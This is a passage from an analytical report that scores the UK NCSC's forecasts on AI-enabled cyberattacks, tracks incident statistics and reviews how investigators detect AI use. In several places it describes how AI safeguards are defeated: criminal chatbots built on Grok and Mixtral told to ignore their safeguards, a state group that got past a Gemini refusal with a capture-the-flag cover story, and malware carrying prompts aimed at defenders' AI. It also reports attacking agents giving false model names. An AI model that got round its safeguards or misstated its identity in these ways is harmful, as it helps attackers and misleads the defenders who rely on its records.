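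However, someone who uses a ready-made framework isn't necessarily a novice. Storm-0940, the Chinese group that attacked hundreds of organisations, also used ARTEX. If a state-linked group and an opportunistic criminal can download the same software, counting the servers that run it is little help in working out which of them gained more.

### AI tools for sale

In January 2024 the NCSC called it "almost certain" that capable groups would make money from AI-enabled hacking tools, which would give better capability to anyone willing to pay. Ransomware developers already rented their software to other criminals for a share of the ransom.

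The forecast was safe because such sales had already begun. Sellers had been advertising WormGPT and FraudGPT, chatbots aimed at criminals, since the summer of 2023. A summary of the NCSC's own assessment by CyberMaterial, a security news site, mentions criminals developing generative AI as a service.

In May 2025 the NCSC judged, more specifically, that it was "highly likely" skilled criminals would concentrate on getting around the safeguards of existing AI models and commercial testing tools, then offer the result as a service. A month later the security company Cato Networks reported that two products sold under the WormGPT name ran on ordinary models, xAI's Grok and Mistral's Mixtral, with instructions to ignore their safeguards. The NCSC had correctly described how the business worked, but both products were already on sale when it published the assessment.

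The ransomware seller in Anthropic's report fits the forecast less well. The NCSC expected capable groups to build tools and novices to buy them, but this seller seems to have lacked the skills to build the ransomware without AI. The product was also ordinary ransomware that AI had helped to write, so its buyers didn't necessarily get any AI.

Free software may also make part of this market unnecessary, because a criminal who can download a framework and an open model has little reason to pay for a disguised chatbot. Sellers can still charge for stolen access to the best commercial models, for stolen passwords, or for software that is already set up. If open-weight models catch up during 2027, as the NCSC expects, stolen access to commercial models will be worth less to sellers, and the other services may matter more.

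The NCSC also expected AI to help companies that sell hacking tools to governments, and in 2025 judged that they would "almost certainly" build it into their products. These companies could give a state with few skilled hackers some of the abilities of a much stronger one. Concern about commercial hacking tools predates most of the AI forecasts. According to the NCSC's *Annual Review 2024* (2024), Britain and France held a conference on the spread of these tools in February 2024. In a foreword, the minister Pat McFadden wrote that advanced intrusion tools were lowering the barrier for criminals and states. He was referring to such tools in general, so his remark is not evidence about AI.

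### What states did with the same models

States had tried commercial models by the time the NCSC published its first assessment. In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI reported that they had closed accounts belonging to five groups linked to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The groups had mostly used the models for research, translation, and help with code and phishing messages. OpenAI judged that the models offered only limited benefits for hacking beyond those of ordinary tools.

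The uses were still fairly conventional in 2025. According to HSToday, a security news site, the NCSC's annual review for that year described state attackers from the same four countries using language models for reconnaissance and to evade detection, improving existing methods rather than inventing attacks. Anthropic's August report went a little further, describing a Chinese group that had used Claude for nine months in a campaign against Vietnamese critical infrastructure. The espionage campaign that Anthropic detected the following month was the first strong public evidence that a state group had handed most of the work to a commercial model.

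States therefore used the same kinds of models as lone criminals, but they could add trained staff, secret intelligence and time. The NCSC was right that states were well placed to use AI, but their data and the models they built themselves mattered less than it had thought.

The NCSC judges that China, Russia and other states are "highly likely" to use AI "routinely" in their cyber operations by 2028 (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *UK cyber agency warns of AI-powered ransomware on infrastructure by 2028*). This may already have happened if "routinely" means every week. If it means in most operations, outsiders can't check the forecast because they don't know how many operations these states run. The NCSC also thinks China is better placed than any other state to attack critical infrastructure with AI, but this is a ranking, not a forecast of an attack.

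The NCSC thinks AI is "unlikely" to change the goals of hostile actors fundamentally. Even if that is true of every existing group, AI could change the overall threat by bringing in new attackers. A hospital with nothing a foreign state would want to steal may still attract a bored teenager or an angry former employee who couldn't have attacked it before.

### Outcomes for novices, criminals and states

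These verdicts use 24 January 2026 as the deadline for the 2024 forecasts, unless the NCSC gave an earlier one.

| Claim | Forecast | Lenient rule | Brier score | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI lowers the barrier for novices | No probability, 2024 | Came true | – | Cannot be determined |
| Capable groups sell AI-enabled tools | "Almost certain", 2024 | Came true | 0.0006 | Cannot be determined |
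| Attackers achieve more advanced uses before 2025 | "Unlikely", 2024 | Did not happen | 0.09 | Cannot be determined |
| Sophisticated uses stay with attackers who have data, expertise and resources | "Highly likely", 2024 | Came true | 0.02 | Cannot be determined |
| Only highly capable states can use AI's full potential | No probability, 2025 | Cannot be determined | – | Cannot be determined |
| States routinely use AI by 2028 | "Highly likely", 2026 | Still open | – | Still open |

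Under the lenient rule for novices, the ransomware seller counts as proof. The strict rule requires an attack on a real victim by someone who demonstrably couldn't have done it alone. For tools on sale, the strict rule requires evidence that buyers got something better than an ordinary chatbot. For advanced uses before 2025, it requires ruling out secret state operations, and outsiders can't rule those out.

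The fourth claim is the most debatable, because the result depends on which operations count as sophisticated. If only operations such as the 2025 espionage campaign count, the claim came true, because a state group probably had all the resources on the NCSC's list. If the extortion of 17 organisations also counts, and the criminal had no special data or large budget, the claim was wrong and scores 0.72.

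In public cases, people with some skill but no team seem to have gained the most from AI. They knew what to ask for and could use AI for work that would otherwise have required accomplices. But the public record is biased towards this conclusion, because AI companies can catch attackers who use their services. A state that runs its own model on its own computers would not appear in their reports.

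### Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

The NCSC's answer seems to have changed twice in two years. In its December 2024 annual review, the agency wrote that the use of AI in defence "will exceed the uplift in any adversary capability", according to its press release *Risk facing UK "widely underestimated"* (2024). It gave no date or probability. In the same press release, its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a "clearly widening gap" between the threat and the country's defences. Both could be true if AI helped defenders more than attackers but too few organisations followed the NCSC's advice.

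Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued nearly the opposite in a September 2026 blog post. Martin reports that Chismon thinks attackers can use AI more freely because they get a clear sign of success, such as an exploit working or malware contacting its owner, and an automated tool can learn from that result. Defenders often get no such sign. If nothing happens after they change a setting, the change may have stopped an attack, or there may have been no attack to stop.

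Mistakes can also hurt defenders far more than attackers. A failed attack usually costs the attacker little. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost for taking over AISI's hardened test network was $168. If an attacker paid the same for each attempt on a real network and succeeded only once in 100 attempts, each success would cost about $16,800, far below the largest ransom demands in Anthropic's extortion case. A defender's mistake, however, can shut down the business. An AI system that takes 1,000 defensive actions a day and gets 99.9% of them right would still make an average of one mistake a day, which might disconnect the payroll server or lock doctors out of patients' records.

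Chismon concluded that a person must weigh each risky defensive action and answer for it. The post recommends starting with low-risk jobs, such as summarising threat reports, and judging other uses by how far an action reaches, how much harm it could do, how predictable its result is, whether it can be reversed, and how critical the system is. Chismon considers making automatic defence safe enough for general use an unsolved problem.

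Six weeks later the NCSC said in its annual review that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders". According to Martin, this is because defenders own or operate the network, can monitor and change it, and can decide what counts as normal behaviour. The NCSC added that the advantage was "not a given" and required clear direction, investment and disciplined adoption.

The September and November statements are compatible, because a defender can have the better position while the attacker has more freedom to use AI. A hospital, for example, knows its own network far better than an intruder does and can put alarms wherever it likes, but it can't let an AI disconnect machines if one of them might control a patient's infusion pump.

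The December 2024 statement is harder to reconcile with Chismon's. It says defenders gain more from AI than attackers do, whereas Chismon explains why attackers can use AI more easily. Both could be right only if defenders' larger gains come later, once they have solved the problems Chismon describes. The NCSC could always make that argument, because the 2024 statement gives no date by which defenders should have gained more.

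As a forecast, the November statement has a similar weakness, because if attackers gain the upper hand, the NCSC can say that organisations didn't invest enough. It makes more sense as advice, and the agency has begun to act on it. A four-week pilot called Project DROMOS grew into a search of live government networks, where AI found hundreds of possible security problems, some critical. The government has also allocated £70 million to a centre that will look for flaws across infrastructure and the wider economy, and £60 million to the first phase of Cyber Shield, a planned national network of defensive AI agents. This funding shows that the NCSC expects defensive AI to be useful, but it also gives the agency a reason to sound optimistic.

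Other agencies have mostly avoided ranking the two sides.

| Date | Source | Statement | What it compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | NCSC | Defensive uses of AI will exceed attackers' uplift | Gains from AI |
| May 2025 | NCSC | Some systems will keep pace with AI-enabled threats and many won't | Defenders with each other |
| June 2026 | Five Eyes agencies | AI could transform both attack and defence within months | No ranking |
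| 2026 | NCSC NZ | AI that finds flaws helps developers, but attackers will use the flaws too | No ranking |
| September 2026 | Chismon, NCSC | Attackers can use AI more freely | Ease of use at present |
| November 2026 | NCSC | Defenders keep the structural advantage | Overall position |

The May 2025 judgment may be the most useful of these, because defenders differ in how much AI can help them. The NCSC saw only a "remote chance", at most about 5%, that everyone would have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027. That forecast was easy, since hardly any technology reaches everyone in two years, but the reasoning behind it matters. A browser developer can use AI to find a flaw, test the repair and send it to millions of people before any attacker notices the flaw. A small factory with a 15-year-old control system doesn't benefit if it can't install the update.

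NCSC NZ makes the related point that the same search for flaws is useful to both developers and attackers. Developers gain if their fix reaches users before attackers exploit the flaw. Chismon's objections apply much less to finding and fixing flaws than to defending a live network, because developers can test a fix on a copy and discard it if something breaks. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which introduces work with the NCSC, lists hardening systems, detecting and investigating threats, and automating the response as ways for defenders to use AI. By Chismon's reasoning, hardening should produce gains soonest and automatic response last.

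A guest commentary for RUSI predicts that if both sides eventually have equally good tools for finding flaws, the advantage will shift to areas where people can still add something, such as niche skills, operations against physical equipment and the use of insiders. Intelligence services have more people who can do this work than criminal gangs do. Cheap AI could therefore help novices most at first but later leave the strongest states further ahead of everyone else.

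## Have attacks become more frequent and more damaging, as forecast?

In January 2024 the NCSC judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks within two years. That outcome depends on defenders as well as attackers, whereas the NCSC's forecasts on phishing, software flaws and automation are about what attackers can do.

British incident counts are mixed. Between the year to August 2023 and the year to August 2025, reports to the NCSC fell by 14%, but the number of nationally significant incidents more than tripled. A year later that number had dropped by 61%. The published totals can't show how much AI contributed to these changes.

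### The forecasts

The NCSC was less sure about ransomware than about attacks in general. It expected AI to help criminals get into networks, mainly through phishing, and judged that this would "likely" contribute to the global ransomware threat. In its press release the same day, it used firmer wording, writing that the improved access "will contribute". In the same release, James Babbage of the National Crime Agency, which investigates organised crime in Britain, said AI was likely to increase the ransomware threat "in the coming years", but gave no deadline.

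In its annual review at the end of 2024, the NCSC (2024) wrote that many states and criminals were "already" using AI to increase the volume and heighten the impact of attacks. This restated the January forecast as fact, in almost the same words, but the NCSC gave no figures for the increase.

In May 2025 the NCSC gave two different probabilities for nearly the same claim. One of its key judgements was that AI will "almost certainly" make parts of an intrusion more efficient, "leading to" more frequent and intense threats. In the body of the assessment, the NCSC judged it only "highly likely" that AI will increase the volume and impact of intrusions to 2027. If there is no increase, the first wording scores 0.95 and the second 0.72.

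Canada's forecast is much harder to prove wrong. In January 2026 the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security assessed that ransomware would "remain a significant threat" for the next two years, which could be true even if the number of attacks halved.

The warnings from later in 2026 sound more urgent but are harder to test. In *The AI shift in cyber risk*, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber agencies wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months". The preceding sentence is about frontier AI models, which they expected to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, so the timeline applies to what the models can do. The agencies did not forecast a number of attacks. Good evidence for their forecast about the models came within five months, when GPT-6.2 Astra took over a test network that the UK's AI Security Institute had expected to withstand attack for much longer.

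In November 2026, Richard Horne of the NCSC came closer to forecasting a number. According to Martin, Horne saw a "real prospect" that incidents would rise on an unprecedented scale in the coming months. Horne thought the danger was that attackers could now find and exploit long-neglected weaknesses on a huge scale, not that AI had created new ways to attack.

### British incidents since 2022

The NCSC publishes its totals in an annual review, and its years run from September to August. A dash marks a missing figure.

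| Year to August | Reports received | Incidents needing NCSC support | Nationally significant | Most serious of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,226 | About 353 | – | – |
| 2023 | 2,005 | 371 | 62 | 4 |
| 2024 | 1,957 | 430 | 89 | 12 |
| 2025 | 1,727 | 429 | 204 | 18 |
| 2026 | 1,831 | 337 | 80 | – |

The number of reports is a poor measure of the number of attacks. Victims report voluntarily, as The Record notes, so the total depends partly on how many want the NCSC's help. In the year to August 2023 reports jumped by 64%, but nationally significant incidents were broadly stable, according to Computer Weekly. The next year reports fell slightly, and the surge described in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Cyber-Attacks Surge as Threats Hit Harder, Warns NCSC* was in the more serious incidents.

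According to Insurance Times, an incident is nationally significant if it seriously affects a large organisation or local or wider government, or poses a considerable risk to central government or essential services. NCSC staff judge what is "serious" and "considerable", so the total could change if they became stricter or more lenient.

The 2025 figures are the hardest to interpret. The NCSC helped with nearly the same number of incidents as in 2024, but it rated 48% of them nationally significant, compared with 21% in 2024 and 24% in 2026. Either attacks were much worse that year or the NCSC graded them differently.

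The number of the most serious incidents rose from 12 in 2024 to 18 in 2025, which supports the first explanation. News reports used different names for this group, such as "critical" in 2024 and "highly significant" in 2025, but the NCSC seems to have used the same category in both years. Expert Insights' *UK Sees A 50% YoY Increase In Significant Cybersecurity Incidents* gives the same 50% rise and calls it the third increase in a row. None of the 204 incidents reached the level above, a national cyber emergency.

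The fall from 204 incidents to 80 in 2026 is too large to be chance if incidents are independent. A yearly total averaging 142, the midpoint, would normally vary by about 12 in either direction. But incidents often come in groups, because many attackers exploit the same flaw at once. One flaw in a Citrix networking product led to 13 of the 62 nationally significant incidents in 2023. In 2025 the NCSC linked at least 29 of the incidents it managed to flaws in a few products, including Microsoft's SharePoint. A year without such flaws would have fewer incidents, but 29 incidents account for less than a quarter of the fall.

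A separate count covers incidents affecting critical national infrastructure, such as energy and water, and the organisations that support it. According to RUSI, Horne said in June 2026 that the NCSC had managed more than 200 such incidents in the year to May, about 75% of them linked to states. Computer Weekly's headline gave the period as five months and attributed all 200 attacks to hostile states. The yearly period is more plausible, because the NCSC supported only 337 incidents of every kind in the year to August. The figures also imply that many incidents affecting infrastructure fall below the nationally significant level.

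### Counts from other countries

In Australia, as in Britain, reports fell while the number of serious cases handled by agencies rose. The Australian Signals Directorate received nearly 94,000 cybercrime reports in the year to June 2023 and about 84,700 two years later. Over the same period, the number of incidents it responded to rose from just over 1,100 to just over 1,200. Since the end of May 2025, Australia has required businesses above a certain size to report ransom payments, so counts from before and after that date aren't fully comparable.

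The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security helped with about 2,190 incidents in the year to March 2024 and 2,560 the following year, a rise of 17%. In the United States, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received slightly fewer complaints in 2024 than in 2023, but reported losses rose by a third to $16.6 billion. Most of that money went to fraudsters, many of whom never break into a computer system.

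New Zealand's early figures show no rise in damage. NCSC NZ's *The NCSC in 2023/24* gives reported losses of NZ$21.6 million for that year, down from NZ$22.4 million the year before.

### Ransomware victims and payments

The British figures on ransomware show a small rise at most. The NCSC received 297 reports of ransomware activity and 327 of data theft in the year to August 2023, according to the IT company Redcentric. Jones gives 347 reports of data theft and extortion for the following year. American victims sent the FBI 2,825 ransomware complaints in 2023 and 3,156 in 2024.

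Ransom payments, by contrast, fell from about $1.25 billion worldwide in 2023 to $814 million in 2024, according to estimates by Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency. Police action is one likely reason. In February 2024, less than a month after the NCSC's forecast, the National Crime Agency and its foreign partners took over the infrastructure of LockBit, which the British agencies considered the leading ransomware group. More victims may also have refused to pay, as the NCSC and insurers were urging them to.

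Victim counts also leave out attacks that are stopped early. In 2024 Canada's Cyber Centre sent 336 warnings to more than 300 organisations that seemed about to suffer a ransomware attack, and it estimates the warnings saved up to C$18 million.

A single attack can do damage that a count of victims doesn't reflect. A ransomware attack in June 2024 on Synnovis, a company that runs pathology laboratories for the National Health Service, delayed operations and outpatient appointments. Constantin reports that the car maker Jaguar Land Rover put the direct costs of its 2025 attack at about £196 million, and that the NCSC thinks the attack contributed to Britain's weak growth of 0.1% in the third quarter of that year. These costs are good evidence of the attacks' impact but don't show whether the attackers used AI.

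### The autumn of 2026

When Horne gave the warning in November, British officials cited the surge in newly discovered flaws as evidence that AI was transforming cyber security, but admitted that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. The NCSC was warning of an unprecedented rise just after its own annual count of serious incidents had fallen sharply. The fall is compatible with the warning, because attackers may need months to turn newly published flaws into attacks, and the count ended in August. A few weeks after the warning, the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but gave no figure.

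The first official figures to show a jump came from New Zealand three weeks after Horne's speech. NCSC NZ's *Cyber security incidents hit highest level in two years* (2026) covers July to September:

| | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | 1,129 | 1,694 |
| Potentially nationally significant | 92 | 179 |
| Direct financial losses | NZ$2.7 million | NZ$5.9 million |

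The middle row is the most striking. In 2023/24 the agency dealt with about 29 such incidents a month, or 87 a quarter, assuming that others didn't also report the ones it detected itself. The figure for April to June 2026 was therefore normal, and the figure for July to September was about twice the normal level. Catriona Robinson, who heads the agency, said that frontier AI was letting attackers find and exploit flaws at unprecedented speed.

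The losses are less alarming than the agency's headline, which says they "surge". They more than doubled from the previous quarter, but they were half the NZ$12.4 million that NCSC NZ had recorded a year earlier, in July to September 2025. A few large thefts can change the total for a small country. The number of reports had also been higher in the third quarter of 2024, long before the models that Robinson was worried about. One quarter in one country is too little to confirm Horne's forecast, though it is a reason to watch the next figures closely.

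### Could AI have caused the changes?

In January 2024 the NCSC suggested its own test, writing that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of operations "will indicate" that attackers have managed to use AI effectively. The test doesn't work, because attacks can increase for many other reasons, including a war, a new criminal group or a flaw in a popular product. It would also give an absurd result for 2026, because the fall from 204 incidents to 80 would mean that attackers had lost the ability to use AI in the same year that Anthropic caught a state-sponsored group using it for most of an espionage campaign.

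A flat series is just as hard to interpret. Suppose criminals try to break into 1,000 companies and succeed with 10% of them, causing 100 incidents. AI then doubles the attempts to 2,000, while better defences halve the success rate to 5%. There are still 100 incidents, although AI has had a large effect. The NCSC allowed for this in 2024, when it expected defenders' use of AI to offset some of the threat.

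To credit AI with a share of the attacks, an analyst has to estimate how many there would have been without it:

AI's share = (observed attacks − expected attacks without AI) ÷ observed attacks

The simplest way to estimate AI's effect is to compare the number of incidents with the earlier trend, but the results are unstable. Incidents needing NCSC support grew by 5% in the year to August 2023. At that rate there would have been 409 in 2025. The NCSC supported 429, so about 5% of them would be due to AI. For 2026 the trend gives 430 incidents, but there were 337, so AI would have prevented 93, which is hard to believe.

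A better test would compare attacks that AI helps a lot with attacks that it hardly helps, over the same period and against similar victims. If phishing increased quickly while thefts by employees stayed level, AI would be a more plausible cause than a general increase in crime or in reporting. New Zealand's figures allow a rough comparison. Reports of phishing and stolen passwords rose by 56% from one quarter to the next, and all other reports rose by about 48%. The gap is small, and every category increased, so part of the rise may come from people reporting more. But AI may also have helped with some of the other attacks, such as exploiting software flaws, which would make the gap smaller.

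Decoy systems would give a cleaner measurement. Researchers could leave identical fake servers on the internet for several years, keep their weaknesses the same, and count the attempts to break in. Better patching and victims' willingness to report attacks would not affect the count. If attempts rose soon after each powerful model became available to download, and fell back when developers blocked its misuse, AI would be the likely cause. Researchers would still miss attacks aimed at specific victims, and would need a way to tell which attempts used AI.

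### Outcomes for volume, impact and cause

The January 2024 forecast ran to January 2026, so the verdicts compare the year to August 2023, the last full year before the forecast, with the year to August 2025, the last full year it covered. This choice favours the NCSC's forecast, because 2025 was the worst year in the series. But if the average of the three years from 2024 to 2026 is used instead, the changes go in the same directions. Reports fall 8%, incidents needing support rise 7%, and nationally significant incidents about double.

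| Claim | Lenient rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of attacks rises | Came true | Did not happen |
| Impact of attacks rises | Came true | Cannot be determined |
| AI causes the rise | Cannot be determined | Cannot be determined |
| AI contributes to ransomware | Came true | Cannot be determined |

For volume, the lenient rule requires a rise in incidents that needed the NCSC's support, and the strict rule also requires a rise in reports. For impact, the lenient rule requires more nationally significant incidents, and the strict rule requires a higher total cost to victims. The NCSC cites research estimating the yearly cost to British organisations at £14.7 billion, but one estimate isn't enough to show whether the cost has risen.

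The first three claims have no Brier score because the NCSC applied "almost certainly" to the whole forecast, including AI's part in it. Scoring the rise alone would credit the agency for a claim it didn't make.

The lenient rule for ransomware requires one confirmed case in which AI did much of the work of extorting real victims. The 2025 extortion campaign run with Claude Code meets this rule because the NCSC treats threats to publish stolen files as a newer form of ransomware, so the forecast scores 0.12. The strict rule requires evidence that AI increased the number of victims or the amount they paid.

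### Forecasts that remain open

| Forecast | Probability | Deadline | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI increases the volume and impact of intrusions (NCSC) | Highly likely | To 2027 | Separating AI from other causes |
| Ransomware remains a significant threat to Canada (Cyber Centre) | None given | September 2027 to January 2028 | Almost impossible to fail |
| Attackers use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure (NCSC) | Highly likely | By 2028 | Meaning of "AI-powered" |
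| China, Russia and other states routinely use AI in cyber operations (NCSC) | Highly likely | By 2028 | Most operations are secret |
| Attackers use AI to exploit known flaws in old infrastructure technology at scale (NCSC) | Likely | By 2028 | No number for "at scale" |
| Attackers still need people (NCSC) | Highly likely | To 2028 | Proving that nobody intervened |
| Unprecedented rise in British incidents (Horne) | "Real prospect" | "Coming months" | No probability or date |

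A single attack would fulfill the forecast about AI-powered malware, and ransomware gangs already hit infrastructure and its suppliers regularly, so the result depends on what counts as AI-powered. If it is enough that a chatbot helped someone write the malware, the forecast is close to certain to come true, because programmers of every kind now use such tools. If the malware has to query an AI model while it runs, for example to decide which files to encrypt, the forecast is much less likely to come true. It would also be easier to check, since investigators might find the instructions to the model in the code.

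Horne's warning could be tested against the NCSC's own record. The largest yearly increases in the series are 779 for reports and 115 for nationally significant incidents. An unprecedented rise from the latest totals would therefore mean more than 2,610 reports or more than 195 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2027. The NCSC recorded 204 nationally significant incidents in 2025, so the rise in these incidents could be unprecedented without their total being a record.

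## How can anyone tell that AI was used in an intrusion?

On 30 November 2026 Canada's government announced that it had found "unauthorized activity" in its networks and suspected that those responsible had used AI. The headline of AFP's *Canada says it was targeted by 'AI-enabled' cyberattack* (2026) puts "AI-enabled" in quotation marks. Even with access to its own networks and help from a signals intelligence agency, the government only suspected that AI was used. In late September the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security had also described AI agents on public websites, including the government's own, as "suspected".

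Most of the evidence of AI use is outside the victim's systems. An intrusion leaves network traffic, log-in records, commands and files on those systems, but the attacker's instructions to an AI model, and the model's replies, are on the attacker's machine or with the company that runs the model. A command that a model wrote can be identical to one that a person typed. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) call the defender's position "blind and passive", because the defender sees only the effects of the attack and can't question the model.

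### The provider's account logs

A company that runs a model can read what an attacker asked and what the model answered. Anthropic used such records to reconstruct the espionage campaign of 2025. Attackers also reveal information by accident. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes an Iranian state group that asked Gemini, Google's AI model, for help with a script. The script contained the address of the group's control server and an encryption key. These details helped Google disrupt the group's campaign.

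Logs are weaker evidence of intent. A group linked to China told Gemini that it was competing in a capture-the-flag contest, a legal hacking competition, and got help that Gemini had first refused. Google notes that the same questions from a real contestant would be harmless. Counting all such conversations as attacks will therefore include students, while ignoring them will miss spies.

An AI provider often can't see what an attacker does with the model's output. An attacker may ask for a phishing email and never send it, or send it to a thousand companies. Google found propagandists using Gemini to draft articles but did not find the articles in circulation. To link a conversation to a victim, investigators usually need other evidence, such as a server address that appears in both the provider's and the victim's records. This is easier when the model itself carries out the attack, because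 the provider's logs then include the results of its commands.

According to Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), some groups also spread their requests over many accounts at several AI companies, so each company may have records of only part of an operation. If an attacker runs a model privately, no AI company has logs of its use.

### Malware that calls a model

The best evidence a victim is likely to find is malware that contacts an AI model while it runs. The first known example is LAMEHUG, according to *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in the catalogue of attack methods maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, found it after receiving reports on 10 July 2025 of suspicious emails to government officials. The senders had hijacked accounts and were impersonating ministry staff, The Hacker News (2025) reported.

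The LAMEHUG malware was disguised as an image generator. While the victim used it, it sent requests to Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model hosted on Hugging Face. The model returned Windows commands, which the malware ran to collect documents and information about the computer. The requests were written into the malware, so analysts could read them word for word and see which model the attackers had chosen.

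This settles whether the attackers used AI, but not who they were or how much it helped them. CERT-UA linked LAMEHUG to APT28, a Russian state group, with only medium confidence, though Google named the same group without that qualification. The requests were for commands to do simple jobs, such as copying office documents to a folder. A competent programmer could have written those commands directly into the malware, so the AI may have helped only a little.

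In November 2025 Google listed five malware families with what it called novel AI capabilities:

| Family | Part played by AI | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FRUITSHELL | Contains prompts meant to get past AI-based security software | Seen in operations |
| PROMPTFLUX | Gets Gemini to rewrite its code | Experimental |
| PROMPTLOCK | A model writes scripts that search, steal and encrypt files | Experimental |
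| PROMPTSTEAL | A model writes commands that collect information and documents | Seen in operations |
| QUIETVAULT | Uses AI tools already on the victim's machine to look for passwords and other secrets | Seen in operations |

The list is easy to miscount. PROMPTSTEAL is Google's name for LAMEHUG, so anyone adding up cases from several reports could count it twice. FRUITSHELL contains prompts, but they are aimed at the defender's AI, and Google's description doesn't suggest that the malware uses a model itself. PROMPTFLUX could not yet compromise a computer. Only two families on the list used a model in real operations.

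PROMPTLOCK, a proof of concept for ransomware that queries a model as it runs, existed a year before the NCSC made its forecast about AI-powered ransomware and critical infrastructure. For the forecast to come true, someone still had to use such ransomware against a power company or a hospital.

If malware calls an AI model over the internet, the victim's network records may show the connection. In an office where hundreds of people use the same AI service, one more connection may not stand out. Finding no such connection doesn't rule out AI use, because the attacker may have used AI to write the malware before the attack began.

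### Traces of generated code

Sometimes the code itself looks AI-generated. In May 2026 Google had "high confidence" that criminals had used AI to help find and exploit a zero-day in a web-based administration tool. It didn't think they had used Gemini, so it had no logs of its own to check. The script was full of tutorial-style explanations, was laid out as tidily as a textbook example, and included an invented severity score for the flaw.

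These traces are good evidence that a model wrote or edited the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and then asked a chatbot for the code. Google also considered the type of flaw when judging whether a model found it. The flaw was a mistaken assumption about whom the program should trust. Google thinks language models are better than older scanning tools at spotting such errors, but human researchers find them too.

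Google found odder traces of AI in two malware families used against Ukrainian organisations. Comments in the code of one, CANFAIL, label the blocks that do nothing. The other, LONGSTREAM, checks the computer's daylight saving setting 32 times. Google thinks the attackers had a model generate this useless code to make the malware look harmless. It is hard to imagine a programmer writing it by hand, but investigators can recognise AI output only when it is this clumsy. As more programmers use AI, investigators will also learn less from traces of it in an attack tool about how it helped the attacker.

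### How accurate are the detectors?

Early general-purpose detectors of AI-written text were unreliable. OpenAI's detector, which the company withdrew in July 2023, had caught 26% of AI-written texts in the company's own tests and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. The same year, researchers at Stanford University tried seven detectors on English essays by non-native speakers, and the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the essays on average. Such errors are a serious problem when checking phishing emails for AI use, because many fraudsters write in a second language. Both the detectors and the models have changed since, so these figures are a poor guide to accuracy today.

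In November 2026, Pasquini and colleagues measured how well a defender can tell which model is behind an attack already known to be the work of AI. They built decoy services and had agents running on 15 models attack them. To get at the passwords and keys inside, an agent had to write short texts or state which model it was using. The researchers identified the right model in about 90% of runs. In a separate test with four agent programs, which connect a model to its tools, they identified the right program 92% of the time.

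Most of that success came from agents giving their own model's name. From writing style alone, the researchers identified the model correctly in 45% of runs on one decoy and 54% on another. Guessing at random among 15 models would be right about 7% of the time, so style helps identify the model, but an investigator who relied on it would be wrong about half the time. On the first decoy, accuracy fell to 36% when the agents had a kind of task the classifier had not seen before.

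In 32% of runs, the agent gave at least one false model name, although nobody had told it to. On one decoy, 13 of the 15 models claimed at some point to be the same retired Anthropic model. An investigator who believed every name would blame Anthropic for attacks that ran on its competitors' models. Pasquini and colleagues reduced the problem by ignoring names that models often gave falsely. When they instructed six models to lie, identification by name fell from 95% to 8%, while identification by style hardly changed.

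They also describe an earlier system that identifies a model's family from the commands it issues, with 98% accuracy. That test used one scenario and only seven candidate models. Neither result includes a false-alarm rate for human attackers, which is the figure a government most needs when deciding whether to announce an "AI-enabled" attack.

### Speed and regularity

Officials often mention speed as a sign of AI, as Canadian officials did when they described Storm-0940 gaining privileged access in under three hours. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024) tested the idea on a much smaller scale and reports that AI agents typically answered a decoy server's prompts within 1.7 seconds, while a person needs several seconds to read and type. But most of the bots that attacked the decoy on the open internet were just as quick. Speed can therefore rule out a person at a keyboard, but it can't distinguish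 AI from the simple scripts that criminals have used for decades.

The attacker's reaction to surprises is more informative. A simple script repeats its list of passwords or stops, whereas a person or an AI agent reads the error message and tries something else. An intruder who adapts to an unfamiliar system faster than anyone could type is probably using AI. Slower adaptation doesn't rule out AI, because an agent that waits for a person to approve each move may look as slow as the person.

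### Servers that identify themselves

Some servers that run agentic frameworks can be recognised from outside. In *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage*, Team Cymru, a company that monitors internet traffic, describes looking up a suspicious address in its internet scans and finding a service there that returned the name "CyberStrikeAI". Traffic records then showed the server contacting FortiGate firewalls. Between 20 January and 26 February 2026, Team Cymru found 21 addresses running the same framework, 16 of them in China, Singapore and Hong Kong.

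A server's location is poor evidence of who controls it. Amazon had published the first address after investigating attacks on FortiGate firewalls. It attributed those attacks to a Russian-speaking criminal. The framework's developer is based in China, and the server was in Switzerland.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security made a broader count in November 2026, covering the servers and other infrastructure worldwide that it could identify as running AI-enabled attack tools. About 46% ran ARTEX, 28% ran CyberStrikeAI, 14% ran PentAGI, and the remaining 12% ran several other tools.

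The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security did not give the total number of servers, so ARTEX's 46% could mean 23 out of 50 or 2,300 out of 5,000. It also gave no earlier count, so the shares can't show whether such tools are spreading. Because it counted only AI-enabled tools, its figures don't measure AI's share of all attacks.

A count of servers doesn't measure the number of attacks, because one server may probe thousands of organisations while another sits idle or belongs to a security company doing authorised tests. A framework whose servers show its name will also seem more common than an equally popular one whose servers don't. Even a confirmed ARTEX server doesn't identify the attacker, since Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have used it. The count also doesn't show which model each server was using or how much a person was directing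 it.

### Seized machines and confessions

An attacker's own computer can provide the most complete evidence, because it may hold the prompts, the model's answers and the stolen files. Investigators occasionally see such material without an arrest. Pasquini and colleagues mention a campaign in which the security company Palo Alto Networks identified a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and an agent program called Hermes Agent only because the attacker had accidentally left session logs and configuration files exposed.

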